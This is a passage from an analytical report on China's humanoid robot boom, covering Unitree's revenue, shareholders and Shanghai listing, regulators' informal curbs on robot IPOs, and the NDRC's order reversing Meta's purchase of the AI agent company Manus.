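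The same source estimated that some robot companies would lose 60% to 70% of their value without revenue from data-collection centres. This implies that the centres provided 60% to 70% of these companies' revenue if investors kept valuing them at the same multiple of revenue, and a smaller share if investors also lowered the multiple. In September 2026 Shao Tianlan, who runs the industrial robot company Mech-Mind, also alleged that some highly valued companies relied on such centres and on deals with related companies. Shao competes with them for investors, but his account of where their revenue comes from matches the source's.

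A government that pays for shared data could help many companies at once, but it is less clear that each city needs its own centre. Unitree writes in its prospectus that it has not yet collected real-world data on a large scale, partly because the industry does not know which technical approach will work or what data it will need. A centre that has bought 100 robots does not need another 100 the next year, so a robot maker that depends on such orders has to keep finding new cities. Each order also brings in less as prices fall. According to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), Unitree's humanoids sold for 593,000 yuan on average in 2023, 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first nine months of 2025. Part of this fall reflects a shift to smaller models.

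### Unitree before its listing

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016 to build four-legged robots, often called robot dogs. The company launched its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023, more than two months before MIIT published its guidelines. The smaller G1 followed in May 2024 at a starting price below 100,000 yuan. In early 2025, 16 H1 robots danced on state television's Spring Festival Gala, one of the most-watched programmes in China. Unitree shipped over 5,500 humanoids that year. Its revenue, in millions of yuan, grew as follows:

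| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 159 | 393 | 1,699 |
| From four-legged robots | 119 | 231 | 698 |
| From humanoid robots | 3 | 107 | 868 |
| Net profit before one-off items | −18 | 78 | 591 |

Customers outside China provided about 44% of Unitree's product revenue in 2025, so Chinese governments cannot have created most of its growth. Public universities may be among its many academic customers in China, but they buy robots for research anyway. Unitree attributes much of the growth to worldwide excitement about embodied intelligence since early 2025, and warns that short-lived demand, such as for rented robots, could fade. In the first quarter of 2026 its revenue was still 68% higher than a year earlier, but its profit before one-off items fell 53% as it spent more on research and advertising.

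The prospectus lists every shareholder as of May 2025. The table combines the funds that belong to the same investor:

| Investor | Type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing and the employee share scheme | Founder and staff | 33.6% |
| Meituan (food delivery) | Private | 10.1% |
| HongShan, formerly Sequoia China | Private | 7.5% |
| Matrix Partners China | Private | 5.7% |
| CITIC Securities | State-controlled broker | 5.0% |
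| Beijing Robotics Industry Investment Fund | City of Beijing | 4.0% |
| Shenzhen Capital Group | City of Shenzhen | 2.7% |
| China Internet Investment Fund | Central government | 2.2% |
| Zhongguancun Science City fund | Beijing district | 1.0% |
| Shanghai science and technology innovation fund | City of Shanghai | 0.4% |
| Other investors | Mostly private | 27.8% |

The public funds in the table owned 10.3% of Unitree, with local funds holding 8.1% and the central fund 2.2%. Meituan alone owned about as much. Including CITIC Securities, which also managed the listing, raises the public share to 15.3%. The true share is probably higher, because private venture funds also manage money from state investors.

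Leia Wang describes the public money as arriving after the 2023 guidelines. Most of it did, but the China Internet Investment Fund and Shenzhen Capital Group owned about 3.1% of Unitree before its first share issue of 2024. The prospectus shows no major change of shareholders during 2023, so they probably invested when Unitree was still making only robot dogs. Beijing's robot fund invested in 2024, when private investors were also buying.

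Unitree has wholly owned subsidiaries in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, where its local public investors are based, and in Chongqing and Ningbo. The subsidiaries could help those investors meet local reinvestment requirements, but Unitree may simply need offices in these cities as it grows.

In June 2025 Unitree raised about 700 million yuan more. Tencent, Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, the carmaker Geely and a fund linked to the state-owned operator China Mobile also became shareholders. None gained control. Before the listing, Wang Xingxing held 34.8% of the shares but 68.8% of the votes, through shares with extra votes.

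Unitree went public on Shanghai's STAR Market in August 2026. It sold 10% of the company at 150.80 yuan a share to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That price valued the company at about 61 billion yuan, almost five times its valuation 14 months earlier and 36 times its 2025 revenue.

Unitree reserved some of the new shares for selected investors. According to the allocation notice in China Securities Journal (2026), four state-owned investors together paid about 549 million yuan: the national social security fund and subsidiaries of an oil company, a power grid operator and China Telecom. DeepSeek paid 141 million and a Tencent affiliate paid 136 million. The state supplied about two-thirds of the money from these six investors, a much larger share than it had held in Unitree a year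 earlier.

### Partners that are also rivals

Electric cars and humanoid robots need much of the same technology, including cameras, laser sensors, electric motors, batteries and software that turns sensor data into movement. Cheung names XPeng, BYD, GAC, Li Auto, Changan and Geely among the carmakers building their own robot teams. XPeng's robot, Iron, uses the company's self-driving system. BYD makes 80% of its robots' core parts itself, which it says cuts costs by 30% to 40%. In 2025 it planned to put 2,000 robots on its production lines.

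Geely owns shares in Unitree, lets robot start-ups test their machines in its factories and develops its own robots. This suits Unitree while it needs money and a realistic place to test, but Geely also learns which tasks the robots do badly and what it would cost to do without a supplier. In its prospectus, Unitree lists carmakers and consumer electronics companies among its competitive threats because they have more resources and more manufacturing experience.

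Large technology companies also invest in robot makers, and some help sell robots or develop their own. Alibaba owns shares in Unitree, which sells its robots on Alibaba's Tmall, among other online shops. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Unitree's competitors. Meituan has backed more than 30 robotics start-ups and could use delivery robots itself. The battery maker CATL led a large funding round for Galbot, and the phone and appliance maker Xiaomi develops a humanoid called CyberOne. Huawei runs an embodied intelligence centre in Shenzhen with the city government and 16 companies.

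The established companies have therefore increased the number of robot makers by starting their own robot projects and by funding those of others. Some could survive a price war on their profits from cars or phones. They can also leave the robot market easily because they would still have their main business, but a start-up that loses a carmaker as a customer may fail.

Unitree has protected itself by doing more of the work in-house. It says it develops and makes over 90% of its core components, including motors, reducers and laser sensors. It still buys many simpler parts from other companies and uses contract workers for much of the assembly. It also imports about a fifth of its materials through Chinese agents, so foreign export controls are a greater risk to its supply chain than a partner changing its mind.

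### Whether anyone planned 150 robot makers

In its guidelines, MIIT envisioned a few leading companies supported by many specialists. These specialists, known as little giants, were supposed to supply parts, adapt robots to particular uses and integrate them into factories, not to build 150 competing complete robots. MIIT also wanted to direct resources to places that already had strong industries. The central government wanted a large industry, but its published goals do not show that it wanted so many robot makers.

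Local rivalry explains the number of humanoid robot makers better than national coordination does, since officials in each city want robot companies of their own. The Beijing and Shanghai plans came before the guidelines, most of the identifiable public money in Unitree came from local funds, and Dongguan set a target for the number of companies. Cheung describes the boom as a closely coordinated national effort, and the policy documents do share priorities and vocabulary. But coordination should have limited duplication, and several city governments are each paying for complete robots that compete with one another.

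Meituan, HongShan and other private investors also invested in the industry, expecting a profit, and Unitree launched its first humanoid before the guidelines appeared. Some of the 150 companies would therefore probably exist without public support, but their number is unknown because private investors may have followed the public funds, as they seem to have done with AI start-ups.

The central government was more selective about which companies would represent the industry. In November 2025 MIIT set up a national committee for humanoid robot standards and made Wang Xingxing and AgiBot's co-founder Peng Zhihui vice-chairmen. MIIT was again endorsing the heads of companies that investors and customers had already made industry leaders.

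Central officials also had good reason to expect many companies to enter the market. Leia Wang writes that subsidies helped about 500 electric vehicle ventures start between 2015 and 2019, and that roughly 400 closed after the government began phasing the subsidies out. The U.S.-China commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* describes a similar pattern across Chinese industry, in which state support produces too many companies, they cut costs and prices to survive, and the survivors, such as BYD, do well abroad. Officials who remembered this could accept 150 robot makers without having planned for them, particularly if local governments and investors bore most of the losses.

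The market is still far too small for so many companies. Chinese makers shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, according to the data provider GGII, and Unitree shipped more than a third of them. If 140 other companies shared the rest, they shipped about 64 each on average. GGII expects output of 100,000 to 200,000 in 2026, but even that would do little for small companies if Unitree, AgiBot and the carmakers sold most of the robots.

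## How regulators tried to slow the humanoid robot boom

On 27 November 2025, while investors were still pouring money into humanoid robots, the NDRC warned of a bubble. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said that new industries had long struggled to balance fast growth against the risk of bubbles and that humanoid robots now faced the same problem, according to Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025) reported that more than half of the industry's 150 or so companies were start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li wanted to stop highly similar products from crowding the market and leaving less room for research. Regulators eventually intervened through stock market listings.

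### The missing entry and exit rules

Li also promised faster work on "mechanisms" for companies to enter and leave the market. These could have been licences for robot makers, minimum technical requirements or arrangements for merging weak companies. As far as public documents show, none existed a year later.

The central government's next documents on the industry were mostly about finding work for robots. In June 2026 MIIT and the commission that supervises centrally owned companies told ten provinces and cities and the relevant state companies to open factories, warehouses, hospitals and other workplaces to robots. Each province had to choose at least 20 places and each company at least 10. In the notice, reproduced in 工信微报's *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), the two agencies also asked them not to all choose the same kinds of workplace. The notice does not limit how many companies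 may make robots.

When Li spoke about robots again on 28 August 2026, she said local governments should build on their own strengths and avoid blind imitation and a headlong rush into the industry. She then announced more training sites, shared data, standards and pilot facilities. Neither Yicai's account of the briefing nor Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) mentions a rule on firms entering or leaving the industry.

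The closest thing to a rule against near-identical robots is a proposal. *推动具身智能产业健康规范发展* (邓, 2026), an essay in People's Daily on 1 December by a researcher at an institute in Hunan, suggests a regulatory "sandbox" that would admit projects according to how risky the workplace is and how independently the robot acts. Because the proposal concerns safety, it would admit a safe robot that closely resembled 20 others.

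### Standards as a filter

Technical standards could also help slow the boom, because buyers can refuse a robot that fails a common test. *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (郭, 2026) describes three steps in the first half of 2026. In February the government published a standards system for the whole industry, from components to safety. On 1 June a method for testing embodied intelligence in simulation and in the real world took effect. Another new standard gives every humanoid a permanent identity number, from manufacture to scrapping, so that the authorities can trace who is responsible after an accident. A draft national guide, still open for comment in late August, calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028.

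So far these standards do little to screen out companies. The testing standard is only a recommendation, as its code, YD/T, indicates, so a company that ignores it can still sell robots. It would matter more if state-owned buyers or the stock exchanges began asking for test results. That would also favor the companies that help write the tests, and the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot are vice-chairmen of the national standards committee.

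### Unitree goes public

On 2 July 2026, seven months after the NDRC's warning, the CSRC approved the listing of Unitree, the industry's best-known company. The Shanghai exchange had accepted Unitree's application on 20 March, and its listing committee had passed it on 1 June, according to 第一财经's *宇树科技IPO最新重大进展* (2026). 叶 (2026), in *宇树科技IPO跑出“光速” 刷新科创板审核纪录*, counts 104 days from acceptance to approval and calls this a record for the STAR Market's pre-review route. That somewhat understates the length of the review, because under this route the exchange examines a draft before the formal application. Officials clearly did not want the bubble warning to hold back the market leader.

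Unitree sold its shares at 150.80 yuan. On 19 August they opened at 1,100 yuan, as Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026) reported, and closed at 845, more than five times the offer price. Unitree's listing announcement warned that only 7.44% of its shares were freely tradable at first, because earlier shareholders have to wait at least a year before selling. At the opening price the tradable shares were worth about 33 billion yuan, but trading in them valued the whole company at 445 billion. The STAR Market also has no daily price limit during a share's first five days.

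By 14 September the shares had fallen to 470 yuan, 57% below the opening price. A week later, Reuters put the fall from the peak at 55%. Investors who got shares at the offer price had still tripled their money, but those who bought on the first morning, as many small investors do with new listings, had lost more than half of theirs in under four weeks.

### A freeze or a slowdown

In early September The Information's *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree’s Volatile Debut* reported that the CSRC was tightening approval for humanoid start-ups. The regulator had informally told some investment banks and investment firms about the stricter standard, a practice known as window guidance. According to 虎嗅's *人形机器人IPO风声趋紧* (2026), a company would need to show recurring revenue, shrinking losses or a major technical innovation. More than 40 robot companies were queuing to list at the time.

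On 21 September Reuters published its own account, which The Straits Times carried. One source said humanoid listings had effectively been frozen. Another said there was no formal ban and described a slowdown limited to the sector. The CSRC did not respond to questions.

Some bankers denied that regulators had singled out robot companies. One in northern China told 黄 (2026), in *人形机器人IPO审核收紧*, that the quality requirements had not changed. Another, in the south, said the CSRC was being stricter with all loss-making companies. Bankers at a leading broker took the message as a reminder to screen their clients properly, not as window guidance, according to 财联社's *机器人IPO门槛收紧* (2026). Bankers also pointed to the weak stock market. The ChiNext index, which tracks Shenzhen's board for growth companies, fell 23% in July. Regulators have a reason to limit listings in any industry when the market is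 falling, because new shares compete with existing ones for investors' money.

The listing applications were delayed, but none was refused. Dobot, a maker of robot arms and humanoids that already trades in Hong Kong, passed its review in Shenzhen on 22 July but had still not moved to the final stage by mid-September. Leju, a humanoid maker, had made no visible progress since May. Deep Robotics answered the Shanghai exchange's 15 questions in August, in 411 pages, and updated its prospectus at the end of September. Other companies, such as the sensor maker Paxini, were still starting to prepare for a mainland listing in the autumn, so they probably did not expect a lasting ban. But by early November no other humanoid maker had followed Unitree onto a mainland exchange, and a slowdown with no end date affects a company that needs money in much the same way as an unannounced freeze.

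### Why listings matter more than business licences

A ban on founding robot companies would not have affected the 150 that already existed, and it would have been easy to get around. Carmakers could have kept building robots without founding anything, and a start-up could have registered as a software or machinery company. City offices would also have had to enforce the ban even though their mayors wanted more robot companies.

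Listings, by contrast, need the consent of one central body, and its decision affects investors long before a company applies. A venture fund makes its money by selling its stake, usually after a listing, and has to repay its own investors by a fixed date. If it expects nothing from a company that never lists, the most it should pay is:

*highest price today = chance of listing × value at listing ÷ (1 + required yearly return)^years until listing*

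If a robot maker has a 40% chance of listing in four years at 10 billion yuan, it is worth about 1.9 billion today to a fund that wants a 20% annual return. A two-year delay in the listing would cut that to 1.3 billion, even if the regulator had not rejected the application. If the chance of listing also halved, the value would fall to 0.7 billion. Leo Wang, a venture capitalist quoted by Reuters, said some robot companies' valuations had already fallen 30% to 50%.

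The pressure to list also comes from investors' own backers. In a state television programme in February 2026, the entrepreneur Qi Xiangdong played an impatient investor who urged Unitree's founder to go public quickly. His character complained that his own backers kept phoning him (Laika, 2026, *宇树科技王兴兴“被催”上市*). Speaking for himself, Qi said that good companies need not rush.

Since 2023, mainland companies have had to file with the CSRC before listing in Hong Kong or abroad, so its influence extends beyond the mainland exchanges. Established companies such as BYD, XPeng and Xiaomi are already listed and can pay for robots out of their other income, so they gain an advantage when start-ups' listings are delayed, whether or not anyone intended it.

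Investors also had reasons for caution besides the guidance. A manager at a state-backed investment firm had largely stopped looking at embodied intelligence projects in June, according to 财联社's *机器人IPO门槛提高，具身智能一级市场预期变了* (2026). That was before Unitree's listing and three months before the first reports of window guidance. The manager complained that many teams only modified open-source software and made demonstration videos.

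### Doubts about state-backed revenue

Bankers describe three tests for robot makers. Their revenue should recur and not depend on subsidies, deals with related companies or data-collection centres. Their losses should be shrinking, and they should ship products in quantity to regular customers. These are the bankers' impressions, since the CSRC has published no criteria.

The first test challenges the way some cities built up their robot industries. Regulators want to know whether anyone would buy the robots without the cities' money. If not, some companies could lose 60% to 70% of their value, according to one unnamed source cited by Reuters. After such a loss, a company that last raised money at a valuation of 10 billion yuan would be worth 3 to 4 billion, and its latest investors would have to accept a listing at a loss or invoke their redemption clauses. Shao Tianlan, the head of Mech-Mind,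 publicly accused rivals of relying on city-funded sales, but he had just taken his own company public in Hong Kong, so a higher bar no longer threatened him.

Lawyers and bankers expect detailed questions about individual orders. 量子位's *IPO遇冷* (2026) reports that framework agreements and cancellable orders do not count as revenue. If an investor or a local fund arranged a purchase, the robot maker must show that the buyer really needed the robots and paid a fair price.

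State ownership of a customer is, on its own, a poor test of whether demand is real. A state-owned power company that reorders inspection robots after using them for a year is a better customer than a private leasing company that buys once to help a friend. 曹 (2026) reports in *刚扭亏就变脸，“杭州六小龙”云深处“带伤”IPO* that many of Deep Robotics' customers are state-owned companies and government bodies that use its four-legged robots to inspect industrial sites. The company faces ordinary business risks. In the first half of 2026 it made a loss of about 9 million yuan on revenue of 259 million and sold only six humanoids, and its largest customer, which accounted for 21% of revenue, is developing similar robots.

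Under its June programme, MIIT wants state-owned companies to put robots to regular use in at least 100 kinds of work by the end of 2026. Robot makers will record the resulting sales as revenue, and the CSRC will find it harder to tell whether those sales reflect demand or official encouragement. Repeat orders would be the best evidence of demand, but they will take a year or more to appear.

Unitree's customer base would also have looked weak to a strict examiner, because research and education provided 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. But Unitree was profitable and sold much of its output abroad, which few of the companies behind it can match.

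### Listings up to December 2026

AgiBot, Unitree's main rival among the start-ups, announced in July that it was preparing to list in Hong Kong, at a hoped-for valuation of 40 to 50 billion Hong Kong dollars. Citing investors, 刘 and 黄 (2026) reported in *智元启动新融资，估值500亿元，IPO暂缓* that in October it was instead raising 1 to 1.5 billion yuan privately, at a valuation of about 50 billion yuan. AgiBot has not commented. Hong Kong normally requires 120 days between a company's last private funding and its first day of trading, which ruled out a listing in 2026. Noetix, a smaller humanoid maker, has reportedly filed confidentially in Hong Kong and could list in 2027.

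The number of applicants in Hong Kong remained large. Securities Daily's *机器人企业上市热 创新生态加速形成* (2026) counted 46 robot-related companies there in June, and 东方财富网's *具身智能赛道IPO变奏* (2026) counted about 20 embodied intelligence companies in early November. The second category is narrower, so the lower count does not show that companies gave up. Hong Kong's rules for specialist technology firms also set no minimum revenue, which suits young companies.

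In early December one robot company, Youibot, published the documents that follow a successful listing hearing at the Hong Kong exchange, according to 张 (2026), in *在《流浪地球2》里打工的机器人，要去港交所敲钟*. Youibot makes mobile robots for chip factories and energy plants. It had revenue of 340 million yuan in 2025 but has not made a profit in nine years. Its progress fits what a Shanghai banker said in September, that industrial robot makers would find listing easier than humanoid makers because their business made more sense.

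Some companies are looking for other ways to get onto the stock market. A group led by Shenpu, a start-up founded in October 2024 to make robots for hotels and care homes, won the bidding to rescue ST Meizhi, a listed company in restructuring. Shenpu would pay about 810 million yuan and become the controlling shareholder without going through a listing review, although regulators could still question any attempt to move its robot business into ST Meizhi.

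Unitree's shares recovered while other robot makers waited to list. They touched 809 yuan on 10 November, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026), even though quarterly profit had fallen 17%. They then fell again, before rising by the daily limit of 20% to 708 yuan on 23 November. *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (Zhang, 2026) links that jump partly to a new government plan to use robots in care for the elderly. A day earlier, securities regulators, who had cooled enthusiasm for robot listings in September, had announced measures to stop a general fall in share prices, including easier borrowing to buy shares.

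### Who decided which electric carmakers survived

Officials and investors see electric cars as the precedent. Roughly one in five of about 500 electric car ventures survived, and at that rate about 30 of the 150 humanoid makers would remain.

The central government subsidised buyers of electric cars, raised the technical requirements for the subsidy over the years and ended it after 2022. Companies that could not sell cars without it closed. MIIT also had to approve carmakers and their models before they could sell, which kept out the weakest. No ministry drew up a list of which carmakers should survive. That depended on customers, although cities sometimes kept failing companies going for a while. In 2020 investors led by the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into Nio, which was running out of money, and the company survived. WM Motor entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2023 despite earlier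 backing from state-owned investors in Shanghai.

The central government has less support to withdraw from robot makers than it had from electric carmakers. There is no national subsidy for buyers, most of the public money comes from cities, and robot makers don't need a permit as carmakers do. Dobot and Leju do not expect to make a profit before 2028, and analysts cited by 东方财富网 expect the first wave of closures within two to three years. Until then, many companies will depend on investors' money. Because the CSRC influences how much of that money is available, it may have more influence over which robot makers survive than any central body had over electric carmakers.

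### The campaign against involution

*Neijuan*, or involution, is the Chinese term for competition so intense that companies exhaust each other without gain. The leadership's campaign against it began with industries such as electric cars and solar panels and did little to stop the price war among AI model developers.

Robot prices have kept falling too. The average price of Deep Robotics' main product line fell from 287,500 yuan in 2025 to 228,200 in the first half of 2026, and its gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) fell from 38.5% to 31.3%. But Unitree's gross margin rose from 44% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while its average humanoid price fell by more than two-thirds. Both companies sell well above production cost, so the proposed ban on selling below cost would not stop them from cutting prices. It also would not address the duplication Li complained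 about, since 20 similar robots can all sell at a profit for a while.

The campaign has changed how central officials talk about robots, and probably how the CSRC treats listings, but it has had little visible effect on the cities. On 11 November 2026, a year after the NDRC's warning, the city of Beijing published a robot plan for 2026 to 2028. China Fund News' *利好来了，北京市重磅发布* (2026) reprints the plan, which promises more funding and aims for at least 200 innovative embodied intelligence companies by 2028, including five world-class humanoid makers and ten leading national ones. MIIT's 2023 goal for the whole country was two or three companies with global influence.

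## Manus: a foreign takeover reversed by Beijing

Start-up investors who cannot wait for a stock market listing can also sell the company to a larger one, often abroad. In April 2026 the NDRC reversed such a sale by ordering Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to give up Manus, a maker of AI agents that Meta had bought four months earlier for more than $2 billion. Manus had moved to Singapore the year before, so the deal was between an American company and a Singaporean one.

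### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong started Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in Beijing in April 2022. Its first product was a browser extension that gave access to several AI models through one interface (Deutscher 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). The company raised $10 million in 2024 and began work on an agent.

The company launched Manus in March 2025 as an invitation-only service. A user could ask the agent to screen ten CVs or find a New York property within a budget. Manus would split the task into steps, pass them to different large language models and return a finished result. Its value came more from coordinating models than from training them.

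In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies had helped drive foreign venture capital out of China, and some Chinese start-ups responded by moving to Singapore, a practice known as "Singapore washing". Manus did the same that summer. Asia Times reports that it cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40 and moved those 40 to Singapore. It also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked visitors with Chinese internet addresses.

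Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* dates the company's Singapore entity to 2023, well before the launch of Manus. But engineers at the Beijing entity had developed the early version of the agent, and Xiao still owned 28% of that entity in early 2025.

By December Manus had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Neither side has disclosed the price, but press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The sale closed that month, and Meta then integrated Manus into its operations, according to O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

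### The order of 27 April

On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would assess, with other agencies, whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exports, data and investment. Reversal seemed unlikely at first. In March an unnamed source told the Financial Times that a reversal would be "messy" and an "extreme outcome", according to eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition*. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

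On 27 April, the NDRC announced in a single sentence that the office it hosts for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The notice gave no reasons and named no company other than Manus. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first publicly confirmed use of this review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

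The legal basis for the review is the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. A foreign investor must file before gaining "actual control" of a company in sensitive fields, including key technologies and important internet services. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that control includes owning more than half the shares, holding enough votes to sway the board, or otherwise having a material influence on the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Zhu Youping, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center, said that Meta would have held 100% of Manus and that neither company had filed.

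A full review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, about five months in total. The order came less than four months after the sale. Under the measures, an investor who has completed a prohibited deal must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so Meta could not challenge it in a Chinese court.

### Authority over a company registered abroad

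The Foreign Investment Law covers foreigners who invest in China "directly or indirectly", and Chambers reconstructs the likely reasoning from this phrase. Engineers in China had created Manus, and the product, the technology and much of the team stayed the same after the move. On this reasoning, Meta indirectly bought a Chinese project and gained control of it when it bought the Singapore company. The word "project" in the notice fits this reading, because it does not specify which company the office had reviewed.

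State media described the case similarly. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarises a commentary by Yuyuantantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The commentary calls the method "look-through review", in which officials look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from and give little weight to where it is registered. A lawyer quoted by CCTV added that the rules still apply if the founders first transfer the business between companies they control.

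The measures refer to buying shares or assets of a "domestic enterprise", but by CCTV's own account the Chinese company had only leftover functions by the time of the sale. The notice does not identify the enterprise or specify how strong a link to China has to be. A founder who wrote a prototype in Beijing before moving to Singapore cannot tell from the notice whether a later sale would need approval.

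In 2020 the United States also acted across borders in this way when it ordered the Chinese-founded ByteDance, whose parent is registered in the Cayman Islands, to sell TikTok's American business. That case had a clearer link to the country ordering the sale, since ByteDance had bought an American company and had about 170 million American users. Congress and the courts also published their reasons when a later law required the sale, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

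### Limits on the founders' travel

The NDRC summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters also reported that the two men could not leave, while former Manus employees continued to work at Meta's Singapore office.

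The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Chambers, described the instruction as guidance, not a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Several news organisations agree that officials wanted the two men to stay, but no public document shows an order. Accounts of travel limits at DeepSeek a year earlier were similarly informal.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the travel restrictions on Manus's founders, and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore (信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*). The report does not establish whether or when the founders became free to travel.

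### Taking the company apart again

Meta obeyed the order, but it took months. It had integrated Manus into its platform, including its advertising system. By 12 June it had cut all operational and data-sharing ties, according to Lee (2026) in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. The financial separation was still incomplete in July.

On 11 August Manus announced that it would operate independently again. It planned to delete data that certain users had generated since the day of the sale, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Those users could make a backup on 23 August and restore it on 25 August. Manus attributed the deletion to legal requirements in unnamed "specific jurisdictions". In early September TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*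 (2026) reported that the founding team was back in charge.

Meta's engineers would keep what they learned while the two companies worked together, even if an order returned the shares and deleted the files. Meta has since put more effort into its own agents and released one called Muse. It is not known whether Manus's methods contributed to it.

### Tencent and the new investors

In July the Financial Times reported that Manus's management and most of its earlier investors were discussing buying the company back from Meta at the $2 billion valuation Meta had paid. The group included Tencent, HSG (HongShan) and the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund. Benchmark was unlikely to take part. Tencent would become the largest shareholder but would not have control, and Manus would stay in Singapore, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称腾讯洽谈欲成为Manus最大股东* (2026). Tencent wanted to build up its AI agent business and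 was testing an agent inside its messaging app WeChat.

A source quoted by 杨 (2026), in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*, said that regulators were directing the change of ownership and that "social capital" would replace Meta's money. If that is right, the central government influenced the choice of new owners as well as Meta's exit. But most of the prospective buyers had owned shares in Manus before Meta did, so regulators may not have chosen them.

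On 8 October Manus announced a funding round of more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The reported announcement does not name the largest shareholder, so Tencent's position as largest shareholder is unconfirmed.

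The named investors are all private firms, although some of their funds may manage public money. The central government thus reversed the takeover without a state fund publicly buying a share, whereas the National AI fund invested in the DeepSeek and Moonshot rounds.

The new investors reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. If the deal went through on the reported terms, those who bought Meta's shares in Manus at the old price doubled their money on paper within months. Meta would have sold the company for what it paid, even though Manus's annualised revenue had grown from $100 million to about $500 million since the purchase.

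Relative to revenue, however, Manus had become cheaper:

| | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to Meta, December 2025 | $2 billion | $100 million | 20 |
| Funding round, October 2026 | $4 billion | $500 million (as of June) | 8 |

The loss of a rich foreign buyer may explain part of the fall, but there are other possible causes. Some of the revenue growth came while Manus belonged to Meta, and investors could not be sure it would continue. Rival agents had also since become popular.

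### The rules other founders now face

The order applied rules from 2021 and did not announce any new ones. The commerce ministry's January statement, however, listed other rules that a company moving abroad could break. Chambers separates those the authorities have used from those they have only mentioned:

| Rules | When they can apply | Use in the Manus case |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | A foreign investor gains control of a company in a sensitive field | The NDRC prohibited the sale |
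| Technology export controls | A company transfers listed technology abroad | Ministry listed them for assessment, no public finding |
| Data transfer rules | A company sends personal or "important" data abroad | Ministry listed them for assessment, no public finding |
| Outbound investment rules | A Chinese company puts money, shares or intellectual property into a foreign one | Ministry listed them for assessment, no public finding |
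| Tax and currency rules | Owners move shares or money through foreign companies | Press reports only |

Zhou thinks the sale raised serious concerns under the export controls. But the most relevant entry in the export catalogue, on speech and AI interaction technology, covers only products designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. Manus may therefore have fallen outside it, which would help explain why the NDRC used the security review instead. According to Yuyuantantian, the review also has the advantage of letting regulators judge a deal as a whole.

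The outbound investment rules could have applied as early as 2023, when the Singapore company was set up, or in mid-2025, when the team left. No authority is known to have intervened at either point. The central government thus tolerated the relocation and intervened only when an American company took control.

Regulators have also made it harder to own a Chinese company from abroad. In a "red-chip" structure, a holding company registered somewhere like the Cayman Islands owns the Chinese business and lists in Hong Kong, so shareholders can sell the holding company without directly transferring any shares in China. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes how the CSRC is restricting such structures. The alternative is to list H-shares, which are Hong Kong-traded shares in a company registered in mainland China.

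Manus may have to restructure. The Information reported in June that it was considering a joint venture registered in China to prepare for a Hong Kong listing. That process will not begin before 2027, according to AsiaOne. A founder who cannot sell to a foreign buyer depends more on listings, where the CSRC also has a say.

The position of foreign investors who want only a minority stake is less certain. The review of technology companies depends on control, so a small stake should not trigger it. But Benchmark also had a board seat at Manus, and the definition of control is broad enough that a director with influence over staff or technology could arguably meet it.

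### Security and the fear of a precedent

State media defend the order on grounds of technology, talent and data. The CCTV-linked commentary argues that Manus developed all three in China and then tried to pass itself off as Singaporean to avoid Chinese rules. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, warned on CCTV that more companies would copy Manus if the authorities let the sale stand. CCTV and the Global Times also stress that Chinese companies can still expand abroad and that foreign investors are welcome.

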